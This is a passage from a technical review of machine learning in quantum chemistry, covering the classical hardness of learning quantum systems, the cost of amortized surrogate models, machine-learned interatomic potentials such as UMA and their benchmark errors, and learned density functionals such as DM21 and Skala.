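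If a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer could efficiently predict these measurements from examples, whatever the distribution of the inputs, an older theorem implies that small circuits could predict them correctly on every input. P/poly, the class of problems that such circuits can solve, would then contain BQP, the class that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time. Few theorists believe that P/poly contains BQP, partly because small circuits could then factor large numbers and break much of today's cryptography. A quantum computer can learn to predict the measurements efficiently.

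These systems are artificial, like the ones in the earlier hardness proofs. Molteni and Dunjko also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, which still calls it an open question whether quantum computers have an advantage in learning about ground states, given how well ordinary learners do within gapped phases.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore turn to how systems change over time. In their task, an ordinary computer can work out the Hamiltonian from measurements taken shortly after the start. Predicting what happens much later can still require a full quantum computation, so a learner running on an ordinary computer fails unless P/poly contains BQP. Chemists are in a similar position with the Schrödinger equation, which they know but can rarely solve exactly.

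*Classical Hardness of Learning Functions of Hamiltonians* (2026) gives another hardness result, based on the assumption that factoring is hard on average. The result holds even when the function of the Hamiltonian that the learner has to predict is known in advance. However, its Hamiltonians are specified by quantum circuits and need not be local, so they are further from real materials.

Theorists can guarantee that a system is easy to learn only if it has a gap. Many insulators have one, but ordinary metals do not, and in many materials the gap closes at the boundary between two phases, where physicists often find the most interesting behaviour. Systems without a gap may still be easy to learn.

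### Is machine learning the rational bet?

Sargsyan and Hsu argue that chemists don't need to settle how hard real chemistry is before deciding what to work on. Their claim is about research priorities: machine learning should be the main route to new approximations, while traditional methods stay in everyday use and supply reference data. They consider three possibilities:

- Real chemistry is about as hard as the worst case. Compact traditional algorithms will then fail, and machine learning becomes necessary.
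- It is easier than that but has no simple formula. Machine learning is then an efficient way to find specialized approximations.
- A simple formula does exist. Machine learning may then help researchers find it.

They argue that traditional methods alone would fail badly in the first case, whereas machine learning "degrades gracefully" when problems are easier than the worst case.

The argument for machine learning is weakest in the first case. If the problems chemists care about were as hard as the worst case, Karp and Lipton's result would rule out small accurate networks as well as small accurate formulas. Machine learning might then be the best option left, but it would still fail. It would succeed mainly in the second case, where chemistry has exploitable structure that is too complicated for people to write down. That case seems the most plausible of the three, and Sargsyan and Hsu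 cite AlphaFold as the precedent for it.

They also estimate how much a network compresses chemistry. There are somewhere between 10³³ and 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, and useful learned potentials have about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. Dividing the number of molecules by 10⁷ parameters gives a compression ratio of 10²⁶ to 10⁵³. A table holding one energy for each of 10³³ molecules would take about 10³⁴ bytes. They conclude that networks must rely on regularities in chemistry, such as an atom's energy depending mostly on its surroundings.

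That conclusion is reasonable, but the compression ratio is not very informative. The Lennard-Jones formula has two parameters for each kind of atom and applies to an unlimited number of arrangements, so its ratio is infinite, yet it is too crude for most chemistry. A model's usefulness depends on how accurate its predictions are across all those molecules, and nobody can check more than a tiny sample. Sargsyan and Hsu warn that published accuracies are averages over test sets and that the larger count includes molecules nobody could make. They add that models can "fail silently", giving confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

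QMA-hardness describes the worst case, so real chemistry may be tractable without machine learning. Sargsyan and Hsu accept that nobody has proved otherwise, but argue that fifty years of work produced hundreds of functionals without converging on a universal one, and left strong correlation largely unsolved. This is decent evidence that there is no simple formula, but much weaker evidence that the calculations are hard, since a problem can have a fast algorithm without having a short formula. For instance, local coupled cluster already handles long alkanes in nearly linear time with no training. Sargsyan and Hsu answer, correctly, that such methods still break down under strong correlation, but a surrogate trained on those methods' results would inherit the same failure.

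They also say that a method without machine learning would prove them wrong if it reached chemical accuracy across most of chemistry, handled strong correlation with a reasonable amount of computation, and needed no extensive fitting to reference data.

### Who computes the training answers?

Molteni, Marshall and Dunjko (2025), in *Quantum Machine Learning Advantages Beyond Hardness of Evaluation*, describe a test for whether data can make a hard problem easy. If an ordinary computer could have generated the data, the data can't be what made the problem easy.

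Most surrogates in chemistry fail this test, because they learn from DFT or coupled cluster results that ordinary computers produced. The reference calculations, training and predictions together are one long ordinary computation, so the proofs about programs without data apply to all of it. Such a surrogate can't turn an exponentially hard problem into an easy one. It does let chemists run the reference calculations once and use the results to answer many later questions, which is very useful when those calculations are feasible but slow.

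Measurements, by contrast, provide answers that don't have to be computed, because physical processes have already produced them. AlphaFold, for example, learned from measured protein structures. Quantum computers may one day be another source of data. Sargsyan and Hsu expect them to supply reference data for difficult systems, which machine learning would then extend to millions of other configurations. Both sources have limits, because physical processes don't solve the worst cases and quantum computers probably can't either.

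*Theoretical Guarantees of Variational Quantum Algorithm with Guiding States* (2025) describes machine learning as "amortized computation", with the computing time moved into a one-time training phase. For example, suppose a reference calculation takes 1 hour, and a model trained on 100,000 of them answers each query in 0.1 seconds. Generating the training data takes 100,000 hours up front, and answering a billion queries takes another 28,000, for a total of about 128,000 hours. A billion reference calculations would take a billion hours, about 7,800 times as long.

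| Number of queries | Hours with reference calculations only | Hours with the surrogate, including training data | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | None (costs 10 times more) |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,003 | None |
| 1 million | 1 million | 100,028 | 10-fold |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 127,778 | 7,800-fold |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 27.9 million | 36,000-fold |

Each surrogate prediction is 36,000 times faster than a reference calculation, but the overall speedup approaches that figure only with an enormous number of queries. Below about 100,000 queries, the surrogate saves no time unless another group has already trained and published the model. The example also leaves out the time spent on fitting the network and on versions that didn't work.

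Checking the model's answers reduces the saving much more. If researchers recalculate 1% of the billion answers with the reference method, they add 10 million hours, and the saving falls from 7,800-fold to about 99-fold. A faster model would then make almost no difference, because the checks take nearly all the time.

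## How well do learned interatomic potentials stand in for quantum calculations?

To simulate a liquid or a vibrating crystal, a computer has to repeat a quantum calculation millions of times, with the atoms in slightly different positions each time. Machine-learned interatomic potentials replace that calculation, which usually uses density functional theory (DFT). The best potentials now reproduce DFT results closely for structures like those in their training data, and they are at least a thousand times faster. They are less reliable for surfaces, reaction barriers and other arrangements that are rare in that data, and they also reproduce DFT's errors.

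### From positions to forces

In a molecular dynamics simulation, the computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats. Each step usually covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Calculating the forces takes nearly all the computing time.

As Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, these potentials write the total energy of N atoms as a sum of one contribution per atom:

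E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

Each atom's energy contribution depends only on the elements and positions of the atoms nearby. DFT supplies the total energy but not the separate contributions, so the network can divide the energy among the atoms in any way that gives the correct total.

Most of the leading models calculate the contributions by a procedure called message passing. One example is UMA, a family of models from Meta that Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) describe in *UMA*. It works roughly like this:

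1. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends on its element.
2. The program finds the atom's neighbours within 6 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and most chemical bonds are one to three ångströms long. In a typical solid, an atom has about 50 neighbours within that distance.
3. The network updates each atom's list using its neighbours' lists, distances and directions. It does this several times. After two rounds, information can reach an atom from up to 12 ångströms away, because its neighbours' lists already depend on their own neighbours.
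4. A final network converts each list into an energy, and the program adds these up.

The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the total energy with respect to the atom's position rᵢ, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, so it pushes the atom in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. Forces calculated this way conserve energy, as real forces do. Some models save time by predicting the forces directly, but Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that this can make simulations unstable and vibrations inaccurate.

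Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Most of the top models build this rule into their mathematics, a property called equivariance. Some of the numbers in each atom's list behave like arrows that rotate with the molecule, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples how rotation affects energy and forces. This reduces the amount of training data needed but takes more computation per atom. Other models learn the symmetry approximately from data, and Creed and colleagues treat the choice between the two approaches as an open question.

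The cutoff makes these models fast for large systems. An atom has about 50 neighbours within the cutoff whether the system contains a thousand atoms or a million, so ten times as many atoms take about ten times as much work. With standard DFT, they take about a thousand times as much. This helps with the second of the three obstacles in the first section, calculations that are feasible but slow.

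### What the design leaves out

Forces between electric charges weaken slowly with distance and extend beyond 6 ångströms. Wood and colleagues give the example of a molecule 7 ångströms above a catalyst. In UMA's small and medium versions, the two don't affect each other because no chain of neighbours connects them.

In many materials the cutoff does little harm because the charges in between screen the distant ones. Creed and colleagues cite work in which short-range models described a liquid accurately but failed for its vapour and for small clusters of its molecules. Interfaces are also sensitive to long-range forces. One remedy, latent Ewald summation, has the network assign each atom a charge-like number and adds the electrical energy between all the atoms, however far apart. Better training can also help. On a benchmark of how the energy changes as molecules move far apart, Wood and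 colleagues report that the error of the small UMA model fell from 195 to 32 millielectronvolts (meV) between versions 1.1 and 1.2, which brought it below the 43 meV threshold for chemical accuracy.

A system's energy can depend on how many electrons it has and how their spins line up, as well as on the positions and elements of its atoms. UMA accepts the total charge and spin as extra inputs, but it handles each value separately, so it generalizes poorly to values missing from its training data. Kim, You and colleagues (2025) left charged structures out of the training data for SevenNet-Omni, their model in *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*.

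A potential also gives no direct information about a material's colour, its electrical conductivity or whether it is a semiconductor, because it does not represent the electrons themselves. Someone looking for a solar-cell material can use a potential to find how its atoms are arranged, but then needs DFT or a different surrogate for the electronic properties.

### OMol25 and UMA

Early potentials each covered one material, so researchers had to produce new training data for every new one. "Universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table, which requires far more data. Meta and its academic partners built the largest set of molecular calculations, Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25). It now holds more than 140 million DFT calculations on about 83 million different molecular systems, covering 83 elements and up to 350 atoms per system (Levine, Shuaibi et al., 2025, *The Open Molecules 2025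 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*).

The team used at least 14 methods to generate the structures. For proteins, they cut out the pocket around a bound drug molecule or metal ion and simulated its motion to get varied shapes. For metal compounds, they attached randomly chosen groups of atoms to randomly chosen metals. To include reactions, they used an artificial force to push atoms together or pull them apart until bonds formed or broke, saving structures along the way.

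The Decoder's *Meta introduces OMol25 and UMA, new open AI tools for molecular research* reports that, when Meta released OMol25, it put the computing time for the dataset's just over 100 million calculations at more than 6 billion hours. That is about 60 hours per calculation, and the total is nearly 700,000 years on a single processor core. But seventy simulations of two nanoseconds each need about as many energy evaluations as the whole dataset contains, and because the data and models are public, most users don't have to supply any of the computing time for the original calculations.

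UMA was trained on OMol25 and four other datasets, which cover inorganic crystals, catalysts, molecular crystals and metal-organic frameworks (porous solids that can absorb gases). Together, the five datasets contain almost 500 million structures and 30 billion atoms. They come from different versions of DFT that give different energies for the same atoms, so the user has to specify which version UMA should reproduce.

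The medium-sized model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. It contains several sets of weights, called experts, and blends them according to the elements present, the charge, the spin and the version of DFT. These inputs don't change as the atoms move, so the program can blend the experts once at the start and run the whole simulation with a single small network.

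By late 2026 several models had reached similar scores on Matbench Discovery, the field's usual ranking, which measures how well a model identifies stable crystals. A perfect score is 1. *ILMlip* (2026) reports a top score of 0.935, while UMA-M reaches 0.929 after extra training to match the benchmark's version of DFT. Creed and colleagues say the top models are now so close that further gains may only reflect inconsistencies in the reference data. Small models are also catching up, and one in the ILMlip family scores 0.788 with only 300,000 parameters. However, small models are less accurate on properties that depend on the curvature of the energy, such as vibrations.

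### How fast are they?

In *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) timed potentials and DFT on a block of 125 tungsten atoms, using one core of an AMD 9654 processor. Universal potentials were at least 1,000 times faster than DFT, and the most accurate one they timed was between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster. Running the potentials on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor cut their times by up to another factor of 100.

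Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* Their calculation on malonaldehyde, a nine-atom molecule, needed 2.6 million evaluations of the energy and forces. Their potential took 13 core-hours on an Intel Xeon processor. They estimate that DFT would have taken 25,000 to 32,000 core-hours, about 2,000 times as long.

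The table shows how many simulation steps per second Wood and colleagues measured on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The timings exclude the search for neighbouring atoms.

| Atoms | UMA-S-1.2 (small) | UMA-M (medium) | Orb-v3 | MACE-MPA-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 21 | 77 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 3 | 30 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

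At 24 steps per second, a simulation of 1,000 atoms covers about two nanoseconds a day. Many important processes, including the folding of most proteins, take microseconds or longer, and simulating one microsecond at this speed would take 16 months. Universal potentials are also 1,000 to 10,000 times slower than classical force fields, according to Creed and colleagues. Researchers can recover some of that speed by distillation, training a small, specialized potential on the predictions of a large one. Creed and colleagues cite distilled models that run 10 to 100 times faster, some of which can handle a million atoms.

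### How closely do they match DFT?

Wood and colleagues compared UMA with DFT on structures held out of its training data and listed rough accuracy targets for practical work. All figures in the table are average errors in meV.

| Energy predicted | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, per atom | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Alloys of many metals, per atom | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
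| Molecular crystals, per atom | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1–3 |
| Molecules of unfamiliar composition, whole molecule | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Binding of an unfamiliar molecule to an unfamiliar catalyst | 65 | 46 | 100 |
| Binding of gas in unfamiliar metal-organic frameworks | 303 | 294 | 100 |

These results are good for a single model that was not adjusted for each task, but the error for metal-organic frameworks is about three times the target. Small per-atom errors can also add up to a large total error, as described in the second section. If every atom in a 100-atom crystal had an error of 17 meV in the same direction, the total would be off by 1.7 electronvolts (eV), or 40 times chemical accuracy. In practice, many of these errors cancel when chemists compare similar structures.

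In the title of their benchmark, Shuang and colleagues claim that universal potentials are "poised to supplant DFT", but they limit the claim to "general defects in metals and random alloys". They tested 26 models on 54,084 structures, including crystals with missing atoms, boundaries between crystal grains, and hydrogen atoms near a fault in an alloy. On most datasets, the best model had a typical energy error of 5 meV per atom or less, which is accurate enough to replace DFT for many purposes.

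They also found good evidence that training on one material can improve these models' accuracy on another. One leading universal model had only 514 structures of pure tungsten in its training data, yet it described tungsten grain boundaries accurately, even at 2,000 kelvin and under severe deformation. A specialized potential trained on just those 514 structures did much worse, so much of the universal model's accuracy must have come from structures containing other elements.

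Results were much worse on two of the datasets. For small clusters of tungsten atoms with exposed surfaces, the models' errors ranged from 19 to 869 meV per atom. On magnesium forced into unusual, high-energy crystal structures, only MatterSim came reasonably close, and its energy error was still 58 meV per atom. MatterSim was trained on data covering very high temperatures and pressures, but it was the worst model on the tungsten clusters. Shuang and colleagues left both datasets out of their overall ranking.

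### Do the simulations come out right?

A potential can predict the energies of separate structures well and still produce a bad simulation, because the atoms may drift into arrangements where its errors are larger. Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Dyna-Mat*. They ran 17 simulations with DFT on metals, alloys, layered crystals, perovskites (a large family of crystals used in some solar cells) and molecular crystals, at up to 1,500 kelvin. They repeated the simulations with 15 universal potentials and compared the results.

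The typical error in the forces fell from 0.166 eV per ångström for the oldest generation of models to 0.054 for the newest. Typical errors in the distances between atoms were below 10%, on a scale where 100% means no better than a random gas. The error in the pattern of vibrations fell from about 25% to 17%, but for one of the layered crystals even the best model had an error of 42%. MACE-MH-1, a model trained on several kinds of data, had the lowest combined error.

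UMA-M had among the lowest average force errors, but its error in the pressure exceeded 1,000% for the platinum-cobalt alloy Pt₃Co. The simulation used the crystal dimensions measured in the laboratory, which were far from equilibrium for UMA. The small UMA model gave reasonable pressures after the team let it adjust the dimensions. Users can avoid this particular failure, but they could not have predicted it from a low average error.

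Learned potentials do worse when they are compared with laboratory measurements. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) simulated about 1,500 minerals for 50 picoseconds each. Two older models, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of them, because the simulation broke down or gave errors above 100%. MatterSim and Orb completed every simulation. No model achieved the 2–3% error in density that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable. UMA's average density error was 5.3%.

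The errors were even larger for stiffness. On 100 minerals with measured stiffness, UMA's predictions of how far a material stretches under tension were off by 79% on average. Wood and colleagues report much better results for UMA on a different set of crystals, with an average error of about 9 gigapascals in resistance to shearing, but they compared it with DFT rather than experiment and first gave it extra training to match that benchmark's version of DFT. Some of the disagreement with experiment must also come from DFT, since the functional behind most crystal training data tends to make crystals slightly too large. Mannan and colleagues' test can't separate DFT's errors from the model's, but both affect an engineer who needs the real density.

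Mannan and colleagues found that simulations failed without clear warning, and that small errors at the start did not guarantee that a simulation would stay stable. A partial remedy is to run several models and see whether they agree. Shuang and colleagues did this with six related models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the size of the disagreement and the actual energy error. This takes six times the computation and can't reveal errors that all the models share.

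### Soft energy surfaces

In 2024, Deng and colleagues found one such shared error, which they called softening. Chemists often picture energy as a landscape in which stable structures lie in valleys and reactions cross the passes between them. In three early universal potentials, CHGNet, M3GNet and MACE-MP-0, the valley sides were not steep enough and the passes were too low.

The learned potentials tended to give values that were too low in every test. They mostly underestimated the energy needed to create a surface or a defect. For more than 90% of 229 compounds, the fastest vibrations they predicted were too slow. Another test covered the energy barriers that magnesium ions cross as they move through a crystal, which matter for batteries. Across 470 paths, the average error was 0.30 eV for the best model and 0.49 eV for the worst, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. Because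 the rate of crossing depends exponentially on the barrier, underestimating a barrier by 0.30 eV at room temperature makes the ions appear to move about 100,000 times too fast.

The training data caused the softening. Most of the data came from DFT calculations that start near a stable structure and lower the energy until they reach it, so the models had few high-energy examples. Deng and colleagues measured softening in each material by plotting the model's forces against the DFT forces and finding the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 1 means no softening. They tested 1,000 compounds in high-energy arrangements, and for all three models the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds.

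An error this regular is easy to correct. If a model's forces in some material are consistently 80% of what they should be, one DFT calculation on a high-energy structure is enough to reveal the error, and researchers can then scale the forces up. Deng and colleagues removed much of the softening with a correction based on a single extra data point. In ordinary fine-tuning, researchers continue training the model on a small set of new DFT calculations for the material they are studying. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that this greatly improves accuracy with a manageable amount of computation, in case studies that include battery electrolytes, faults in metal crystals and boundaries between solids and liquids.

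However, the model's softness can also bias the new data. Researchers often simulate the material with the universal model, then pick structures from that simulation for the DFT calculations. If the model is too soft, the simulation will produce the wrong structures. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this approach for liquids with an iterative one, which fine-tunes the model at regular intervals and uses each improved version to generate the next batch of structures.

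Newer universal models show much less softening. The OMat24 dataset, which supplies UMA's inorganic crystals, includes about 100 million structures whose atoms have been displaced or are moving at high temperature, and Creed and colleagues say that this resolved the softening. Barriers are still difficult to predict. Creed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the error in the barriers was 0.74 eV even though the error in the energy of the system was only 0.008 eV. Structures at the top of a barrier are rare, so they have little effect on an average error, but they control how fast the reaction goes.

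### Inherited errors

Even a potential that matched its training data perfectly would reproduce the errors of the method that produced the data, which for most universal potentials is DFT with an approximate functional. It would also reproduce errors caused by careless settings in the DFT calculations. In Gawkowski and colleagues' tests, predictions of forces and vibrations improved steadily from one generation of models to the next, but predictions of pressure did not. They suspect that the large datasets were computed with settings precise enough for energies and forces but not for the internal stresses that determine pressure.

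Training on coupled cluster results instead of DFT could make learned potentials more accurate. However, 100 million CCSD(T) calculations would require too much computation, so researchers combine a few of them with many calculations from faster methods. In transfer learning, they train a model on DFT first and then adjust it with a smaller set of coupled cluster results. In delta-learning, the model predicts only the difference between a fast method and an accurate one. This difference is usually simpler to learn than the full energy, but researchers have to run the fast method for every prediction. Dral and colleagues cite a version with several levels of correction that cut the computation needed to produce the accurate data by 99%.

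For crystals, more accurate reference data often come from a better density functional, not from a method beyond DFT. Only 0.5% of the structures in SevenNet-Omni's training data had energies from r²SCAN, a more accurate functional than the one used for most of the others, but Kim and colleagues report that the model reproduces r²SCAN energies well. Training on such data can make a model more accurate, but its accuracy is still limited by that of DFT.

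Dral and colleagues argue that a potential can also be more accurate than any of the methods it learned from. They trained one model on calculations of ammonia that used four methods, from Hartree-Fock to CCSD(T), with a smaller and a larger set of orbitals. Chemists have formulas for how the energy changes as the set of orbitals grows, so they can extrapolate from two sets to an infinitely large one. Applying such a formula to the model's predictions gave an average error of 0.017 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data. The same extrapolation from real quantum calculations gave an error of 0.010.

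Their second example was malonaldehyde, in which a hydrogen atom moves between two oxygen atoms. Many functionals include an adjustable share of an energy term from Hartree-Fock theory. Dral and colleagues trained a model on functionals with shares of 0, 25 and 100%, and gave it the share as an input. They then used two CCSD(T) calculations to find the best share, 45.5%. At that share, the average error along the hydrogen's path was 0.14 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.46 to 0.84 for the three training functionals. This improvement depended on having CCSD(T) results for the same reaction. The splitting of energy levels caused by the hydrogen tunnelling through the barrier, which spectroscopists can measure, still came out 38% too high. Part of that error comes from the approximate theory of tunnelling, since a potential trained on CCSD(T) also gave too high a value.

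Both examples concern a single small molecule with dense training data. Dral and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can make universal potentials more accurate than the methods they were trained on. When they switched their universal model, OMNI-P1, from imitating DFT to imitating coupled cluster, it became more accurate but was still less accurate than running DFT directly. For a model like that, fitting error is a bigger problem than error in the reference method. The reference method's accuracy matters more for models that already fit very well, such as UMA-M, which comes close to DFT's own accuracy on some tests of the energy needed to bend a drug molecule into shape.

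Reference data more accurate than DFT is hardest to get where DFT most needs correcting, because CCSD(T) is too slow for large systems and fails for strongly correlated ones. Potentials trained on coupled cluster data have therefore progressed mostly on small organic molecules, which DFT already describes fairly well.

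## Can a neural network supply the missing part of density functional theory?

Most universal interatomic potentials reproduce the errors of density functional theory (DFT), and most of those errors come from one term, the exchange-correlation functional. A neural network that supplied a better version of this term would make both DFT and any potential trained on its results more accurate. Microsoft's Skala, the leading attempt, is now more accurate for ordinary molecules than the best widely used hand-built functionals, and for large molecules it needs less computation than they do. Its results for transition metals are only average, and it is much less accurate when electrons are strongly correlated.

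### What the missing term describes

In Kohn and Sham's equations, the energy of a system with electron density ρ has four parts:

E = T[ρ] + V·ρ + J[ρ] + E_xc[ρ]

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not repel each other. V·ρ is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei. J is the energy of electrical repulsion within a smooth cloud of charge with density ρ. A computer can calculate all three, and the exchange-correlation functional, E_xc, is the rest of the total energy.

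The remainder exists mainly because electrons are not a smooth cloud. Electrons with the same spin keep apart because of the Pauli exclusion principle (exchange), and all electrons keep apart because they repel each other (correlation). J also wrongly includes the repulsion between each electron and its own share of the cloud. In a hydrogen atom, which has only one electron, E_xc should cancel J exactly. Most approximate functionals don't quite cancel it, and chemists call the leftover the self-interaction error.

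### Functionals built by hand

The simplest approximation treats each point in a molecule as part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. This is the local density approximation (LDA), and its exchange part is a short formula:

E_x = −0.93 × ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) dr

Here ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of spin-up and spin-down electrons, and the integral sums the contributions from every point in space. Theorists improved on LDA by adding ingredients in stages, a sequence they call Jacob's ladder.

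| Rung | Added ingredient | Growth of cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | The density at each point | N³ | LDA |
| GGA | How steeply the density changes there | N³ | PBE, revPBE |
| Meta-GGA | The electrons' energy of motion there | N³ | SCAN, r²SCAN |
| Hybrid | Some exchange energy calculated from the orbitals, as in Hartree-Fock | N⁴ | B3LYP, PBE0, ωB97M-V |
| Double hybrid | The unoccupied orbitals | N⁵ or more | |

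The first three rungs use only information from each point and its immediate surroundings. The exact functional depends on the density everywhere at once, and hybrids capture part of that dependence but require more computation.

Theorists have chosen the formulas in two ways. Some functionals, such as PBE, follow mathematical rules that the exact functional must obey. Others have parameters fitted to data. In 1993, Axel Becke fitted a formula's three mixing parameters to 116 data points, and B3LYP descends from that formula. Sargsyan and Hsu call his fit supervised learning with a small training set, and they describe the whole ladder as feature engineering by hand.

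### Better energies, worse densities

In 2017 Michael Medvedev and colleagues compared 128 functionals from several decades. Energies kept improving with newer functionals, but electron densities were most accurate around 2000 and then got worse. Medvedev's group blamed the decline on functionals with many fitted parameters and few physical constraints.

The exact functional would give both the right energy and the right density. An approximate one can give a good energy from a bad density if the error in the density offsets the error in the functional itself. These errors may not cancel for a molecule unlike those used to fit the functional.

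The finding led to a published dispute between Kasper Kepp and Medvedev's group. Sargsyan and Hsu summarize the comparison as applying most directly to atoms, and the wider question as whether functionals were getting closer to the exact one or relying on errors that cancel. They take the finding as a sign of overfitting. That seems fair for some heavily fitted functionals, but it doesn't show that newer functionals are worse for chemistry, since a functional can describe isolated atoms poorly and still describe bonds well. Sargsyan and Hsu also count ωB97M-V and r²SCAN, both developed after 2000, as real advances. They cite a test of 200 functionals in which ωB97M-V was the most balanced and the two main remaining problems were self-interaction and strong correlation.

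### DM21

Google DeepMind designed its 2021 functional, DM21, to address those two problems. Both appear in calculations that pull simple molecules apart. A stretched H₂⁺ ion has one electron shared between two distant protons, so each proton has half an electron. Approximate functionals usually give this state too low an energy. In stretched H₂, each atom has half a spin-up electron and half a spin-down one, and the calculated energy is usually too high. Using a neural network does not by itself fix these errors. *Grad DFT* (2023) describes a neural functional that bound H₂⁺ too strongly, and H₂ and N₂ too weakly.

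The exact energies of such fractional electrons follow known rules, and DeepMind trained DM21 to obey them by penalizing violations. This was a sensible response to overfitting because it constrained the network with facts about the exact functional as well as benchmark energies.

Researchers soon questioned how well DM21 generalizes. DeepMind had trained and tested it only on molecules, and *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022) warned that functionals tend to become less accurate for molecules when they also have to work for solids. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that DM21 "does not extrapolate to transition metal chemistry". In *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), Trushin and Kühne note that other groups had trouble getting DM21 calculations on transition metals to settle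 on a stable density.

DM21 was also slow. It is a local hybrid, so the share of Hartree-Fock exchange varies from point to point, and the program has to calculate that exchange separately across the grid. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that basic versions of local hybrids can take longer than double hybrids, and that local hybrids are not widely used because there are too few faster versions. They also report that DM21 was less accurate than ωB97M-V on the field's standard benchmark, with an error of 3.97 kilocalories per mole compared with 3.23. Most chemists therefore had little reason to switch to DM21.

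### How Skala works

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, took a different approach with Skala. They kept the inexpensive inputs of a meta-GGA and trained a network to work out the long-range dependence from them. Their formula is the LDA exchange formula with one extra factor:

E_xc = −0.93 × ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr

The network supplies f, a number between 0 and 2 at each point. If f were 1 everywhere, the result would be LDA exchange. The upper limit of 2 enforces a known bound on how negative the exact energy can be. The calculation has four steps:

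1. The DFT program places between 10,000 and a million grid points around the atoms. At each point it calculates seven numbers from the density, its steepness and the energy of motion of the two kinds of spin.
2. A small network processes each point separately.
3. For each atom, the network combines the information from the surrounding grid points into a summary at the nucleus, processes it and passes the result back to the points. It does this three times.
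4. A final network converts the information at each point into f.

Skala passes information between distant grid points through the nuclei, which keeps the work proportional to the number of atoms. Connecting every grid point to every other could require a trillion connections. The long-range part has only about 54,000 of Skala's 385,217 parameters, but including it roughly halves the error. Skala can be thousands of times smaller than UMA-M, the interatomic potential with 1.4 billion parameters, partly because the Kohn-Sham equations supply most of the energy.

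### Training data and densities

The current version, Skala-1.1, was trained on about 400,000 energy differences calculated with CCSD(T) or better. The largest groups are 118,000 atomization energies (the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms) and 114,000 energies along reaction paths. Luise and colleagues excluded from their own datasets any molecule for which the "triples" part of CCSD(T) supplied more than 6% of the atomization energy, because a large share suggests strong correlation, which makes CCSD(T) itself unreliable. The training data therefore contain few examples of strong correlation, the condition that causes DFT the most trouble.

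Skala's accuracy depends heavily on the kinds of data in its training set. When that set contained only stable structures and reaction paths, the molecular shapes Skala predicted were no more accurate than a GGA's. Adding about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules made its predicted shapes as accurate as those of the best hybrids.

Training a functional is harder than fitting a table of energies, because a DFT program uses the functional repeatedly while it searches for the density with the lowest energy. A flaw in the functional can lead the search to the wrong density. Luise and colleagues first trained Skala on fixed densities from B3LYP, with the coupled cluster energies as targets, then continued for 20,000 steps on densities that Skala had produced. Once the calculations converged reliably, the errors in the energies fell together with the errors in the dipole moments, which measure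 how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. Skala's final dipole error was 14% lower than that of the best hybrid functional they tested.

This is encouraging given Medvedev's finding, because better energies did not come with worse densities. But a density can have the right dipole moment and still be wrong in detail.

### How accurate is it for molecules?

The standard benchmark, GMTKN55, has 55 subsets covering reactions, barriers, molecular shapes and the weak forces between molecules. It includes mostly main-group elements, such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine, and leaves out transition metals. A separate benchmark, W4-17, tests atomization energies. The table gives errors, in kilocalories per mole, reported by Luise and colleagues.

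| Functional | Type | GMTKN55 (weighted) | Atomization, 183 ordinary molecules | Atomization, 17 strongly correlated molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | GGA | 8.35 | 7.22 | 17.44 |
| r²SCAN | Meta-GGA | 7.25 | 3.84 | 11.67 |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 6.38 | 3.73 | 5.25 |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 | 1.66 | 6.36 |
| Skala-1.1 | Learned | 2.80 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

Skala reaches chemical accuracy for the atomization energies of ordinary molecules. Atomization energies make up the largest part of its training data. Its average error is also below 1 kilocalorie per mole on many of the GMTKN55 subsets, including several sets of reaction energies and barriers. The overall GMTKN55 figure isn't directly comparable to that threshold, because the benchmark gives extra weight to subsets with small energies.

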